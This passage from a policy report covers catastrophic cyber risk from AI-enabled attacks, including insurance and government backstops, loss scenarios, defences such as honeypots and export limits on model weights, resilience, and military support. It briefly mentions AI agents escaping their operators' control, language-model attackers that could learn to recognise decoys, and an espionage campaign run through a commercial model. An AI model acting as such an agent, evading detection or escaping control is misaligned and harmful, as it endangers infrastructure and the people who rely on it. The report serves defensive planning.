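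The Treasury simulated a worse scenario, in which a self-spreading program locks the data on computers that share an operating system. Insured losses were $3.29 billion for a once-in-a-century event, an amount the insurance industry could pay, and $49.21 billion for a once-in-a-thousand-years event, more than five years of American cyber insurance premiums. The second figure is much less certain than it looks, because nobody has a thousand years of data and AI is changing how often attacks succeed.

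Insurers exclude risks they can't price. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A customer's policy may therefore not cover the worst case. Customers may also have to go to court to find out whether they are covered, because judges haven't settled what counts as "cyber war", according to FDD. A few insurers see an opportunity, and *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators* (Recamara, 2026) describes one new product. But the reinsurer Swiss Re said in September that extreme losses across many customers exceed what private companies can carry (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*).

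### Government backstops

A backstop is a government's promise to pay part of the losses that insurers can't bear. The main American one dates from 2002, when insurers had largely stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest. The programme doesn't cover losses above $100 billion a year, and it expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

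The US terrorism risk insurance programme has never paid a claim (Recamara, 2026, *TRIA has never paid a claim*). The Treasury tested it against a hypothetical combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Virginia. Insured losses came to $14.6 billion, 88% of them from the cyber part. The government would pay about $4.85 billion, which it would later recover through a surcharge on policies, and insurers would pay the rest. Insurers' deductibles add up to about $63 billion, slightly more than the insured losses from the September 2001 attacks in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

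A cyber catastrophe might not qualify. The law covers acts that are violent or dangerous, and GAO warns that a cyberattack may not meet that test. The act must also be an attempt to coerce the public or the government, so criminals who lock hospital computers for money probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a foreign army that had lost control of an AI agent.

FDD therefore wants a separate programme that starts paying when the whole industry's cyber losses exceed a set total. Insurers would still pay the first part of the losses and a small share of the rest, and would have to provide anonymised incident data. State insurance regulators and some trade groups told the Treasury that this is premature, because companies can still buy cyber insurance, whereas terrorism cover had almost vanished in 2001.

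The regulators are right that there is no shortage of ordinary cyber insurance, but that is weak evidence that cover is available for catastrophic losses. A trigger based on total losses has the advantage that nobody has to prove who was responsible before help arrives. But the programme would still exclude war, so it would not cover some of the worst possible incidents.

Governments without a financial backstop for cyber incidents tend to improvise one. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company and its suppliers. Rescues like this can make other companies less careful. A government that agrees the terms beforehand can demand something in return, such as proof that a company has restored its systems from backups in a test.

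### What a severe incident could look like

Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge have published two of the best-known estimates of extreme cyber losses, one in 2015 for a hypothetical power failure and one in 2023 for a hypothetical payment outage.

| Scenario | Estimated damage | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion | A day in some areas, weeks in others |
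| An attack disrupts a major financial payments system | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion worldwide | Economic losses continue for five years |

These ranges are wide because the estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Lloyd's members also sell insurance against such events. Neither estimate gives much weight to deaths. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some people in Puerto Rico waited about 11 months for electricity, and researchers estimated that there were 2,975 excess deaths in the months after the storm. The storm also wrecked roads and homes, so the power failure caused only some of those deaths.

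Sceptics can reply that nothing close to these scenarios has happened. John Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, said in 2015 that squirrels had been the biggest threat to the American grid so far. Hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine for no more than six hours in 2015, and in Kyiv for about an hour in 2016. In 2021, the owner of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut it down for about five days as a precaution after a cyberattack.

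The best evidence that cyberattacks can cause long and widespread disruption comes from attacks on shared suppliers and large organisations. In February 2024 criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments. Many hospitals and pharmacies couldn't bill insurers for weeks, and the company's owner put its own costs at about $3 billion, although the disruption was still far from a catastrophe.

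The dispute over power grids is mostly about physical damage. Engineers can close an open circuit breaker in minutes, but a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. The Idaho National Laboratory showed that such damage is possible in a 2007 test, when it wrecked a diesel generator by sending it malicious commands. Wrecking dozens of different generators at once would be much harder, even with AI.

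The sceptics are probably right that any single attack is unlikely to be severe, but preparing for a severe incident can still be worthwhile. A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion, for example, is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, which would justify spending billions on preparation.

### Four layers of defence

Defences against autonomous cyber agents can delay their spread to attackers, protect the likely targets, detect the agents or disrupt them once they are operating. None of these layers is reliable alone.

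Developers can delay the theft of a powerful model by limiting how much data may leave a data centre each day. If the limit were 10 gigabytes, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 140 days instead of about three hours. However, a thief might still carry out a disk, and the limit does not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review for American policymakers, describes access controls as useful for gaining time but unlikely to last.

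A country can use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68%, at an average cost of $152 per task. This is good evidence that AI can write patches, but someone still has to install them. The telecommunications company Verizon found in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using.

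Defenders can detect intruders by planting honeypots, decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch. In one experiment, attackers built on language models spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. Stopping the attackers, rather than only slowing them down, seemed to require decoys that respond to what the intruder does. More capable agents may learn to recognise decoys, so defenders need to repeat these experiments with each new generation of models.

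Companies can disrupt an agent by cutting off its model or computing power. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and warned its victims within about ten days. That worked because the attackers were using Anthropic's computers. If they had run an open-weight model on rented machines, a cloud company would have had to notice the attack, and most cloud companies check little more than a customer's payment details. Governments could also consider shutting down parts of the internet, but that could do as much harm as the agent.

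### Resilience

Resilience means keeping essential services running, or restoring them quickly, after an attack succeeds. Its advantage over the four layers is that it helps whether the cause is a foreign army, a criminal, an escaped AI agent or a faulty software update. Dubber and Lazar recommend separating networks, keeping manual controls and storing records offline.

**Separated networks** stop an intruder in the office computers from reaching the machinery. Colonial's attackers got into its business systems, but the company closed the pipeline partly because it feared they would reach the machinery too. With better separation, its managers might have felt confident enough to keep pumping. Separation tends to erode because engineers want to read gauges from home and suppliers want to maintain equipment remotely. Operators should therefore have testers regularly try to get from one network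 to the other, now that AI agents can find routes through a network that its builders didn't know about.

**Manual operation** is the main reason the 2015 power cuts in Ukraine were short. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. When ransomware hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, retired workers came back to help because they remembered how to run the plants without computers. Countries that have automated more, or whose experienced staff have left, can't rely on manual operation.

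Manual operation also takes a lot of people. Suppose a water company has 60 pumping stations, and each needs a half-hour visit every six hours. The visits would take 120 hours of work a day. Six field workers on eight-hour shifts can provide 48 hours, enough for 24 stations. The company needs to decide in advance which 24 matter most, and where it could borrow nine more workers to cover the rest.

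Companies need **offline copies** of the data required to rebuild their networks. In 2017, the NotPetya attack destroyed every copy of the data that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network, except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office. Maersk used that copy to recover, rebuilding about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Companies also need backups of different ages, because if an intruder has been inside for months, the recent ones will be compromised too.

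**Practising recovery** shows whether a country's other preparations work. The software company Cohesity surveyed 3,200 technology and security managers, and three-quarters of those whose organisations had suffered a serious attack said that recovery took longer than their target. On average, it took nearly twice as long as the target (Hinton, 2026, *Recovery Took Twice As Long As Planned. Nobody Priced For That*). Cohesity sells recovery products, so it has an interest in this finding, but Ireland's experience was worse. Criminals locked the health service's computers in May 2021 and handed over the decryption key within a week, yet full recovery took more than four months.

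Britain has set a testable target for recovering from a total electricity shutdown. By the end of 2026, its electricity system must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. Equivalent targets for payments, water and hospitals would be useful, provided that someone outside the operator checks that it can meet them.

Defenders who rely on AI also need a fallback in case it fails or becomes unavailable. One of GAO's policy options is to require simpler rule-based tools or manual procedures as backups for critical security work. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June suggests that the risk of losing access to an AI system is real.

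### Why organisations ignore old advice

Most of this advice is decades old. The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. A new capability is easy to demonstrate to a board, but security is hard to measure, and its benefit is the absence of incidents.

GAO's experts named cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems as obstacles. They also cited fragmented regulation and poor data sharing. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise finds that requirements differ between sectors and lag behind the technology. It recommends that Congress pay for repairs at local utilities and other vulnerable organisations, and that CISA lead a national system for tracking breaches.

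Harmonising the rules would reduce paperwork somewhat, but it wouldn't give small water companies the money to replace their equipment. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of these systems. Several states and water associations sued, partly over the cost, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months.

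FDD reports that insurance, which was supposed to improve security by charging careless companies more, has done little because insurers still rely mainly on what customers say about themselves. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, lists economic incentives among the main factors that will determine whether AI increases the risk to whole systems. The power company in the earlier example had good information but a poor incentive, so more advice would not have changed its decision. Small utilities need grants tied to a few tested measures, while large ones can reasonably cover their own costs if the law requires it.

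### What should the military do at home?

One reason to involve the military is that it has trained specialists who can work around the clock, along with vehicles, generators and radios that don't depend on the public network. The armed forces and intelligence agencies may also know which foreign group is responsible and what it is likely to do next. In a catastrophe, any of this could help a water company that has only one technician.

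There are stronger arguments for civilian control than tradition. Companies may hesitate to open their networks to an organisation that also exploits security flaws, and citizens may reasonably fear surveillance. Soldiers who are good at breaking into foreign networks don't necessarily know how a particular waterworks runs. The worst attack might also come during a war, when the armed forces would be busy defending themselves. Many reservists have civilian jobs in technology, so calling them up could take them away from the companies that most need them.

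The United States, Britain and Germany all put civilians in charge and let them ask for military help:

| Country | Who leads | How the military helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA helps victims and the FBI investigates | Federal forces assist civilian agencies on request; governors can call up the National Guard | The law generally bars federal troops from police work |
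| Britain | The National Cyber Security Centre and the ministry for each sector | Ministers approve requests for military aid | Civilian bodies must normally lack the capacity themselves |
| Germany | The Federal Office for Information Security, under the interior ministry, and the states | The armed forces give technical assistance on request | The constitution restricts military action at home |

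Countries organise their response to cyber incidents differently. An American governor can quickly send in National Guard specialists, as Minnesota's did in July 2025 after a cyberattack on the city of St Paul. Britain's lead civilian cyber agency is part of GCHQ, so intelligence can reach defenders easily, but the agency is less separate from offensive work than its German counterpart.

In July 2021 ransomware paralysed the German district of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, which could no longer pay welfare benefits. The district declared a disaster, the first in Germany over a cyberattack, and soldiers helped with the recovery. Their help was useful, but the state of emergency still lasted nearly seven months. The district has only about 160,000 people, and no army could give the same help to hundreds of districts at once.

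The military should be a reserve under civilian direction. It can probably contribute most by warning operators about foreign attackers, disrupting those attackers abroad and lending people for tasks they have rehearsed with the operators. Written agreements should limit what soldiers may see on a company's network and forbid them to keep any flaws they find there for later use.

Civilian leadership also requires a capable civilian agency. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, which makes it harder for the agency to take on the larger role that CSIS proposes. If governments let such agencies shrink while military cyber budgets grow, the armed forces may end up in charge during a crisis only because nobody else has enough people.
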